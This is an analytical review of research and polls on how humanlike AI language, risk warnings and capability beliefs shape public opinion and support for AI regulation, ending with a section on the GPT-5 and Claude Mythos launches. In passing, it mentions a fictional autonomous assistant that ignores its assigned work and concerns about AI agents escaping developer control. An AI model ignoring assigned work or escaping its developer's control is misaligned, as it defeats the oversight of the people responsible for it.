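The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The values in the third and fourth columns come from applying the formula *d* = 2√(*F*/df) to the published *F* statistics, where df is the residual degrees of freedom. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

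| Effect | Exp. 1 (254 people) | Exp. 2 (256) | Exp. 3 (741) | Exp. 4 (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived mind | 1.47 | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sentience on perceived mind | – | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | – | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentience on perceived harm | – | 0.32 | None | None |
| Autonomy on support for bans | None | – | None | None |
| Sentience on support for bans | – | 0.30 | −0.15 | None |

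Describing Corion as sentient affected perceived mind far more than describing it as autonomous did. But participants rated, among other things, how far Corion had feelings, and those in the sentience groups had just read that it did. These very large effects therefore largely show that people believed what the researchers told them about a fictional machine. They don't show that people held an inflated belief about it, since the description was true in the story.

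In the first experiment, participants read nothing about whether Corion could feel, yet they rated the autonomous version as much more sentient (*d* = 1.30). In the third and fourth experiments, participants also read whether Corion could feel, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell to about 0.25. People seem to have inferred sentience from autonomy when they had no direct statement about it, and mostly to have accepted such a statement when they got one. Writers who worry that "autonomous agent" suggests a machine with feelings could probably prevent most of the misunderstanding by adding that it has none.

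Only the third and fourth experiments support the claim that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does. In the first two, the effects were almost the same (0.28 and 0.32). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about a sentient Corion may have assumed it was also autonomous, and found that threatening. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, since sentience alone greatly increased perceived autonomy.

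### Why threat did not become support for bans

Describing AI as autonomous made people see it as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but did not significantly change support for bans in any of them. The added fear seems not to have affected policy preferences, even though people who saw AI as more harmful were more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58).

But autonomy increased perceived harm only slightly, so it could not have raised support for bans much. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. Even if that correlation existed entirely because perceived harm causes support, support should have risen by only 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The measured effect was 0.12, which was not significant with 254 people. In the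 fourth experiment, the expected increase was 0.06, too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people.

These results leave open whether making people more afraid of AI makes them want more regulation, but they suggest that reading about one autonomous assistant is a very weak way to change policy views. Based on the fourth experiment, any effect on support for bans is probably no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The bans also fit the story poorly, because someone alarmed by an assistant that ignores its assigned work might want it tested or switched off but have no opinion about AI-enhanced humans.

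Describing AI as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment and reduced it in a later one. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news after ChatGPT's launch may have changed how people reacted, or that explicitly labelling AI as autonomous and sentient clashed with participants' existing ideas. They removed the labels in the fourth experiment and found no effect. That experiment was the largest, so its result is probably the most reliable, and the two earlier effects may have been due to chance.

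### Chatbots that behave more like people

Participants in these experiments read or heard about AI, but people also form impressions of a chatbot from its name, tone and timing. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o. In the first study, of 1,100 people, 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike after about four minutes, and 75% rated it as conscious.

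That second figure would alarm the critics, but it may be due in large part to the question participants were asked. When they explained in their own words why the chatbot had or hadn't seemed human, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 23% mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

The researchers then tested different designs of the chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, varied its speed, wrote informally and showed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The humanlike design raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but it had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

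Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that trust did not rise in every country, whether they measured it by survey or in a game with real incentives. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. These differences between countries are uncertain, because the country samples were smaller and even the effect on how human the chatbot seemed was significant in only three of the six countries (Brazil, Germany and the United States).

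### Wording, claims and design

Critics argue that humanlike language makes people see a mind in AI, so they overestimate what it can do, trust it too much and support the wrong policies. The experiments support the first part of this argument when the language includes a claim about the AI, as in the companion video and the descriptions of Corion. They give much less support to the rest. People who saw more of a mind in language models did not rely on them more, and those who chatted with a more humanlike chatbot did not think it more competent.

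Hou and colleagues' result fits this pattern because they kept the claims the same and changed only the words. Most readers presumably know that a model doesn't "learn" the way a person does, just as they know that a computer virus isn't a biological one. The companion video gave viewers a reason to change their minds, since it presented the idea that language models might be genuine social partners.

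The distinction between wording and claims is not always clear. "The model lied" and "the model produced a false statement" describe the same output, but the first implies an intention to deceive, which may be the very point in dispute. An editor who has to preserve the meaning can't replace one with the other. Hou and colleagues therefore tested humanlike language mostly where it makes the least difference to the facts. Their result is a good reason to worry less about humanlike verbs in explanatory articles, but it doesn't show that an advertisement can harmlessly call a chatbot a friend.

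A humanlike design can affect how people judge an AI even when it makes no claim about what the AI can do. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, people were more likely to hand every mathematics problem to an AI called "Morgan" than to a featureless black box. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on perceived competence, but they asked people for an overall rating, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux had them choose who should do which task. A humanlike design could mislead people about which tasks a chatbot does well without changing their overall opinion of its competence.

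### One reading session and years of exposure

All these experiments measured opinions within a single session, whereas the critics mainly worry about language that people encounter every day. By 2026 most participants had been reading about AI that "thinks" for years, and 89% of Hou and colleagues' sample had used a chatbot. Showing some of them one more example would therefore reveal very little about the effects of long-term exposure.

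Effects too small for an experiment to detect could add up. If each humanlike article made readers 0.02 points more positive about AI's effect on society, Hou and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it. If these effects accumulated without fading, twenty such articles would shift opinions by 0.40 points, as much as the text about dangers shifted them in the other direction. There is no evidence that the effects accumulate. People may stop noticing a familiar metaphor, and their own experience with chatbots may influence their opinions more.

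Chen and colleagues found some evidence that experience influences people's judgments. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities before answering questions with Theta's help gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave them 5.41. Average cognitive ratings also fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though humanlike language about AI was common during that period. However, the two samples consisted of different people, and the researchers had screened them differently.

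An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Bender and Inie are particularly concerned about people prone to delusions, who would make up a tiny part of any general sample. They also object to the term "artificial intelligence", and cite research in which people associated it with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems". Hou and colleagues kept the term "AI" in their plain text, so their experiment did not test its effect.

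A better test of long exposure would use software to rewrite the news articles and chatbot replies that participants see for several months, removing humanlike language for half of the participants. The test would need about 7,000 people to reliably detect an average shift of 0.05 points in views of AI's effect on society, judging by how much opinions varied in Hou and colleagues' experiment. That is nearly ten times as many people as read the four edited texts in that experiment.

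## Risk warnings, capability beliefs and support for regulation

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity reached a wide audience in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement. It called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics, including Emily Bender, objected that such warnings distract from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction suits technology companies.

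The evidence goes against the critics' claim, at least for people's worries in the short run. It is much less clear that warnings, or a higher opinion of what AI can do, make people want more regulation. Most people already want more regulation, for different reasons.

### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific in 2024. All were American except half of those in the second study, who were British.

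Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should have rated those risks lower. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The *p*-values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

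| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
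| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on immediate harm were also increases, but only one was significant.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third study. The results of the two studies differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second study included British participants and had each person rate only one statement of each kind, which may have contributed to the difference. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if this kind of distraction exists, it is probably small.

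These ratings don't fully test what the critics fear. A participant could give every risk a high score, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so extinction warnings could crowd out other subjects there without making any individual less worried about those subjects. The control group also read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI.

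The capability question is also a poor measure of capability beliefs. Participants had to say how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could cause a disaster but that people will prevent it has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix several judgments, so they added separate ratings of likelihood and impact in the second study.

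That study also measured support for AI governance, but the article uses only the three ratings to test the distraction claim. Its main results therefore show that a few headlines can make AI seem more dangerous, but not that they make people want more oversight.

### A reminder of the year 2100

Another experiment tested whether thinking about the distant future changes local politicians' expectations of AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, about half in spring 2022 and the rest in spring 2023. An appendix to the preprint describes the experiment. Some officials, chosen at random, read that children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100, from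 −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

Officials who had read the reminder gave ratings 0.12 points more positive than those who had not (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). The difference could be due to chance, but if the reminder made officials more pessimistic, the effect was probably very small.

The reminder was very mild. It mentioned no danger, and the question already asked everyone to think about 2100. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, and it did not measure whether the reminder affected support for regulation.

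### Who supports regulation

Surveys consistently find that people who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest recent survey, of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI "requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. Support was strong in all seven countries, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

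Support was higher among people who were older, richer or better educated, and among those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. People who knew more about AI were also more supportive, which goes against the idea that demand for regulation comes mainly from ignorance.

The knowledge test was narrow, however. It had three questions, and respondents counted as knowledgeable if they got all three answers right: face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone who knows what a deepfake is has already heard of one way to misuse AI, which may explain their support for regulation better than any general understanding of the technology.

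*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* examines the link with perceived risk in more detail, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. The survey measured perceived risk as agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm people in the USA.

The table shows the change in support for slowing AI development and for bans on advanced AI associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude. The changes are in standard deviations and are adjusted for demographics, exposure to AI and the other attitudes.

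| Attitude | Slowing development | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | not significant |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People whose perceived risk was about 1.6 points higher on the seven-point scale scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing development and about one point higher on support for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing development and from 20% to 46% for bans, assuming the higher of the two published starting figures is the one for slowing development.

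The way the survey measured attitudes may exaggerate the link between seeing AI as risky and supporting bans on it. Respondents scored high on risk if they agreed with all four risk statements, and high on support for bans if they agreed with all three statements about bans. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and they would have scored high on both. A general dislike of AI could also lead someone to rate it as dangerous and to favour banning it, without the first opinion causing the second.

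Among the local officials, expectations about AI were hardly linked to support for regulation. In the preprint's analysis, which adjusted for party and other characteristics, the officials' average expectation of harm was only 0.05 points higher for each extra point of support for regulation on a five-point scale, and their expectation of benefits was practically the same. Party was linked to support far more strongly, with Republicans about 0.7 points less supportive than Democrats.

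Each official answered only some of the questions, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which may have obscured the relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that politicians' views on regulation follow from what they expect AI to do.

### Heavy users and people who never use AI

People may fear AI for its mistakes as well as for its power, so the risk they perceive doesn't show how capable they think it is. Polls on regulation rarely ask what people think AI can do, so comparisons between people who use AI a lot and those who don't are a rough substitute for asking them directly.

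The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 68% said "too little" (*Artificial Intelligence* topline report, 2026). Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it from once to a few times.

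| | Never used AI | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Expect AI to be bad for the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect AI to be good for the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |

Heavy users were far less likely than non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country, but only slightly less likely to think the government had done too little. The eight-point difference on regulation could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. Non-users were also about twice as likely as heavy users to think the government had done too much, so they did not uniformly favour more rules.

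Many people who are optimistic about AI also seem to want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports an earlier survey from February and March 2026. Of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little. So did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, though that group had only about 90 people, so the figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

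### From "AI is powerful" to "regulate it"

Believing that AI is more capable could make people both more afraid of it and more trusting of it. People who trust AI more tend to support restrictions less.

The coefficients from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* can show how these tendencies might cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising someone's opinion of AI's capability by one standard deviation raised their perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations and their trust in AI technologies by 0.5. Their support for slowing AI development would then rise by 0.098 (0.2 × 0.49) because of the risk and fall by 0.090 (0.5 × 0.18) because of the trust. The overall effect would be almost zero, even though both attitudes had changed.

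The calculation treats correlations as causal, but they may not be. The experiments on the invented assistant Corion did not settle whether they are.

People can also want rules because they think AI is not good enough. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults surveyed had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Some of the rest presumably doubt that AI would choose well. Others may think a person should answer for such decisions, however accurate the AI is. Better performance might persuade the first group but not the second.

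People can also support regulation without thinking that very powerful AI is close. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer than AI that matches experts, though very few thought it would never exist. The public's forecasts of AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were very likely far too slow. Many people therefore seem to want strict rules for AI even though they underestimate how fast it is progressing.

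*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from that autumn, gives a more precise idea of how much support comes from people who are not afraid of extinction. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, the other 13 percentage points of support must have come from the 27% who were unconcerned or gave no opinion. At least 48% of that group therefore supported the standards.

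Capability beliefs may still affect which rules people want, or how urgently they want them, but the surveys rarely ask about both capability beliefs and policy preferences in enough detail to tell. An experiment could give some people an accurate account of what current AI can do and then measure their perceived risk, trust and policy preferences separately. Measuring only overall support for "regulation" could easily miss opposite effects like those in the calculation above.

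### When almost everyone already agrees

When support is already high, a warning has little room to raise it. If a warning persuaded one in five of the people in the Quinnipiac poll who did not support safety standards, support would rise from 86% to just under 89%. An experiment would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. A message could raise that support by at most three percentage points, so researchers who found no effect could conclude almost nothing about whether people had believed the message.

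Support for regulation can rise considerably when it starts lower, as it did among local officials. According to Hatz and colleagues, the share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans, but only from 75% to 84% among Democrats, most of whom already agreed.

In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do. Taken at face value, this would mean that officials came to support regulation without becoming more worried, perhaps because AI had become a more prominent issue.

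That conclusion is fragile, because the main analysis counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When the researchers instead treated these answers as missing and estimated them, officials in 2023 expected AI to be worse for the US economy and for democracy than officials in the earlier survey had, by 0.38 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale. The two surveys also questioned different officials, and much else happened between them. Support for regulation clearly rose, but the data can't establish whether changed expectations caused the increase.

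Questions about specific restrictions avoid the problem of near-universal agreement. In the 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, average agreement was 4.9 out of 7 for regulation that slows AI development and 4.7 for banning AI smarter than humans. These averages leave room for an experiment to detect either a rise or a fall in agreement.

### Approval, priority and trade-offs

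A person can support regulating AI and still care more about other issues. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about as many people gave the same importance to protecting workers, and that most gave it to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

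These answers show which aims are most popular, but respondents could call every aim very important and did not have to choose between, for example, human control and protecting jobs. The poll also did not ask whether the issue of AI would decide how they voted. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither.

Some polls try to include a trade-off. When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% supported them and 9% opposed them. In the survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. In the same survey, 97% agreed with having rules at all, though the two questions also differed in other ways.

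AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right", and 8% thought it was "too slow". Most respondents may therefore have seen slower development as a second benefit of safety standards. A harder question would weigh the standards against something respondents want. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, for instance, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, so a pollster could ask whether people would still support safety standards if new treatments arrived a few years later.

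Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation more directly. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would be national or international.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. This preference is clear but well short of the near-unanimous support found with simpler questions. The 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps for government over firms and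 international over national rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. This fits the idea that perceived risk affects what people want regulation to do, as well as whether they want it. The preference was weaker in India, and in China the result was not statistically significant.

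Opinions on particular policies can also change independently of general support for regulation. Between Annenberg's surveys in spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may oppose a local data centre more because of electricity bills or noise than because of what AI can do.

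The local officials' support also varied by policy, so a single figure for "AI regulation" would hide large differences. In the two surveys combined, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But 58% opposed a universal basic income, and more officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one.

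Wording also affects opinions on the pace of development. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Together that is 77%, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and mentioned safety, while AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace. Someone who thinks the pace is about right might still want companies to wait for a safety check.

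### Polls that advocacy groups pay for or publicise

Several of the most striking figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Both have a stake in the results. A sponsor can influence a poll's results by choosing what to ask, how to word it, and which answers to publish. A compilation like Public Citizen's can report every figure correctly and still leave out polls less favourable to its case.

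Sponsorship does not seem to explain the high level of support here, since AP-NORC, Annenberg and Quinnipiac found broadly the same thing. Sponsorship matters more for questions that only one group has asked. For example, the Future of Life Institute's phrase "slow, heavily regulated development" combines two ideas that some people might want to separate.

Advocacy polls can still contain useful comparisons. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), from a progressive advocacy group, reports an online survey of 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. Separate questions asked what worried them more about regulating AI and about government regulation of business in general. Most Democrats (71%) and Republicans (62%) gave the same answer about AI, but they split on business in general, with 65% of Democrats giving one answer and 61% of Republicans giving the other.

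So voters did not simply apply their usual view of regulation to AI. But Hatz and colleagues suggest that voters could eventually divide along the traditional lines for and against regulation, because people often follow their party's leaders once an issue becomes partisan.

### What people take the warnings to mean

A warning can increase concern even if people misunderstand it. The 2023 statement called for the risk of extinction to be a priority, but did not predict extinction. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Readers would therefore misunderstand the warning if they concluded either that most experts expect AI to kill everyone or that the danger is pure fiction.

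To find out which message people take from a warning, researchers would have to ask them what it claimed, including how likely the disaster was and what would cause it. Questions about concern don't measure this. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 90% could both have answered "very concerned".

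The 2023 survey used a much stronger statement, that AI is "likely to cause human extinction". Agreement averaged 3.86 out of 7, slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4. Average agreement was higher that AI may harm people in the United States (4.94) and future generations (5.07). People on average expected some harm without thinking extinction likely, which is close to what the expert warnings claimed. But these answers are three years older than Quinnipiac's, and the average could be near the midpoint even if many people strongly agreed or disagreed.

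In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, participants thought AI less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, but rated the impact of the two about the same if they happened. Taken literally, this would mean that participants considered a threat to humanity's existence no worse than, say, an increase in misinformation. They may have given both the highest ratings the scale allowed, or they may have rated the impact of existential harm lower because they did not expect it to happen. Either way, they seem not to have answered exactly the question the researchers meant to ask, and a poll on the severity of AI risks could have the same problem.

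A common argument behind some warnings is that AI able to match human experts could soon help to build AI that far surpasses them. The Future of Life Institute found that few Americans expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The others might agree that superhuman AI would be dangerous and still see no hurry to prepare for it.

Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 33% chose autonomous agents harming humanity and 52% chose humans using AI to do so. The majority could have taken the warnings seriously and still thought misuse was the greater danger. But the two concerns call for different rules. A person worried about misuse might want companies to check who their customers are, which would do nothing to stop an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. People with either concern could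 have told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards.

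## GPT-5 and Claude Mythos: two model launches in the argument over regulation

People also treat the launch of a new AI model as evidence for or against warnings about AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed, and a White House adviser said the "doomers" had been wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking, and critics accused the company of using fear as advertising.

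People who took GPT-5 as a sign that AI had stalled were wrong. Critics of Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos had a better case, since some of the company's figures were rough and hard to check. But outside tests supported its claim that the model was far better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws.

### What OpenAI promised and what users got

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls the model a "significant leap in intelligence" that would give everyone access to expert-level ability. At a briefing before the launch, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* adds that Altman saw the model as a major step towards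 AGI.

OpenAI's own results were more modest than Altman's comparison. On an internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases.

GPT-5 also worked badly at first. It was several models under one name, with a "router" that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists the problems at launch as a broken router, tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. With the router broken, someone who asked a hard question could get a poor answer from the faster, weaker model and blame GPT-5 as a whole.

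OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, and brought it back after users protested. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported Altman's admission that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth had a fair complaint, but it had little to do with how capable the new model was. The protests also don't show what share of users was disappointed.

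The name raised expectations too. Transformer pointed out that a new number had previously meant a much bigger model, trained with far more computing power, whereas GPT-5 was a refinement. OpenAI had released the reasoning models o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so users had already seen much of the improvement. GPT-5 looked like a large step from the GPT-4 of 2023 but a small one from o3.

GPT-5 was on the existing trend in METR's time horizons. That trend has weaknesses, and the same issue of Transformer reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote working code that was too untidy to use without changes. But earlier models had this flaw too, so it isn't evidence that progress stalled with GPT-5.

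OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause serious biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. Few users would have seen what the model could do in these fields.

### Two reports that seemed to confirm a stall

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

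The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's success rate fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Many readers took these results as proof that the models could not really reason.

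Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. The models had to list every move, and a tower of 15 discs takes at least 32,767. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that such a list would exceed the limit on the length of their answers, and that models could write a short program to produce the moves instead. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

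Models were already failing at around ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. But even a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and 15 discs practically never.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had dismissed Lemoine's claim about LaMDA, still thought the result was damning, because ordinary software solved this puzzle decades ago. He had a point about reliability, because a system that loses its place in a long procedure is risky to depend on. But the Apple researchers compared models available at about the same time, so their results could not show whether progress had slowed.

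In August, news outlets also reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. *The GenAI Divide*, a report by an MIT project called NANDA, was the source of the figure. It drew on interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

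The 95% figure applies only to AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so roughly one pilot in four succeeded. About 40% of organisations had put general chatbots to use. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them.

Critics objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative. They also noted that NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of product the report recommended. The report attributed most failures to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into a company's work. It also found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbots for their jobs. A firm can fail to make money from a very capable model, so the failure rate was poor evidence of what AI could do and no evidence of whether it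 was still improving.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

On 9 August, two days after GPT-5 came out, the investor David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they rested on the assumption that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) on Marginal Revolution.

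Others were losing interest in AGI. Fortune (2025) described a "wholesale vibe shift" towards pragmatism. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

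Sacks had a reasonable argument against the prediction that a single company would race away from the others, since no company's models had pulled ahead. He acknowledged that this could change, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) included that caveat. But *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario of the time, put the start of rapid self-improvement in 2027, so it didn't predict a runaway leader in August 2025.

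Many warnings about AI don't depend on one company winning. Criminals can misuse any of five similar models, and close competition gives each company a reason to rush its safety tests. Sacks's evidence was about who would control powerful AI, but he used it to dismiss a much wider set of worries.

Those who took the warnings seriously answered mainly with measurements. Transformer cited GPT-5's place on METR's trend and warned that the launch would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". An online commentator called Prinz told Krishnan that his proof depended on which model OpenAI had named GPT-5. The company could have given the name to o3, or to an unreleased reasoning model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

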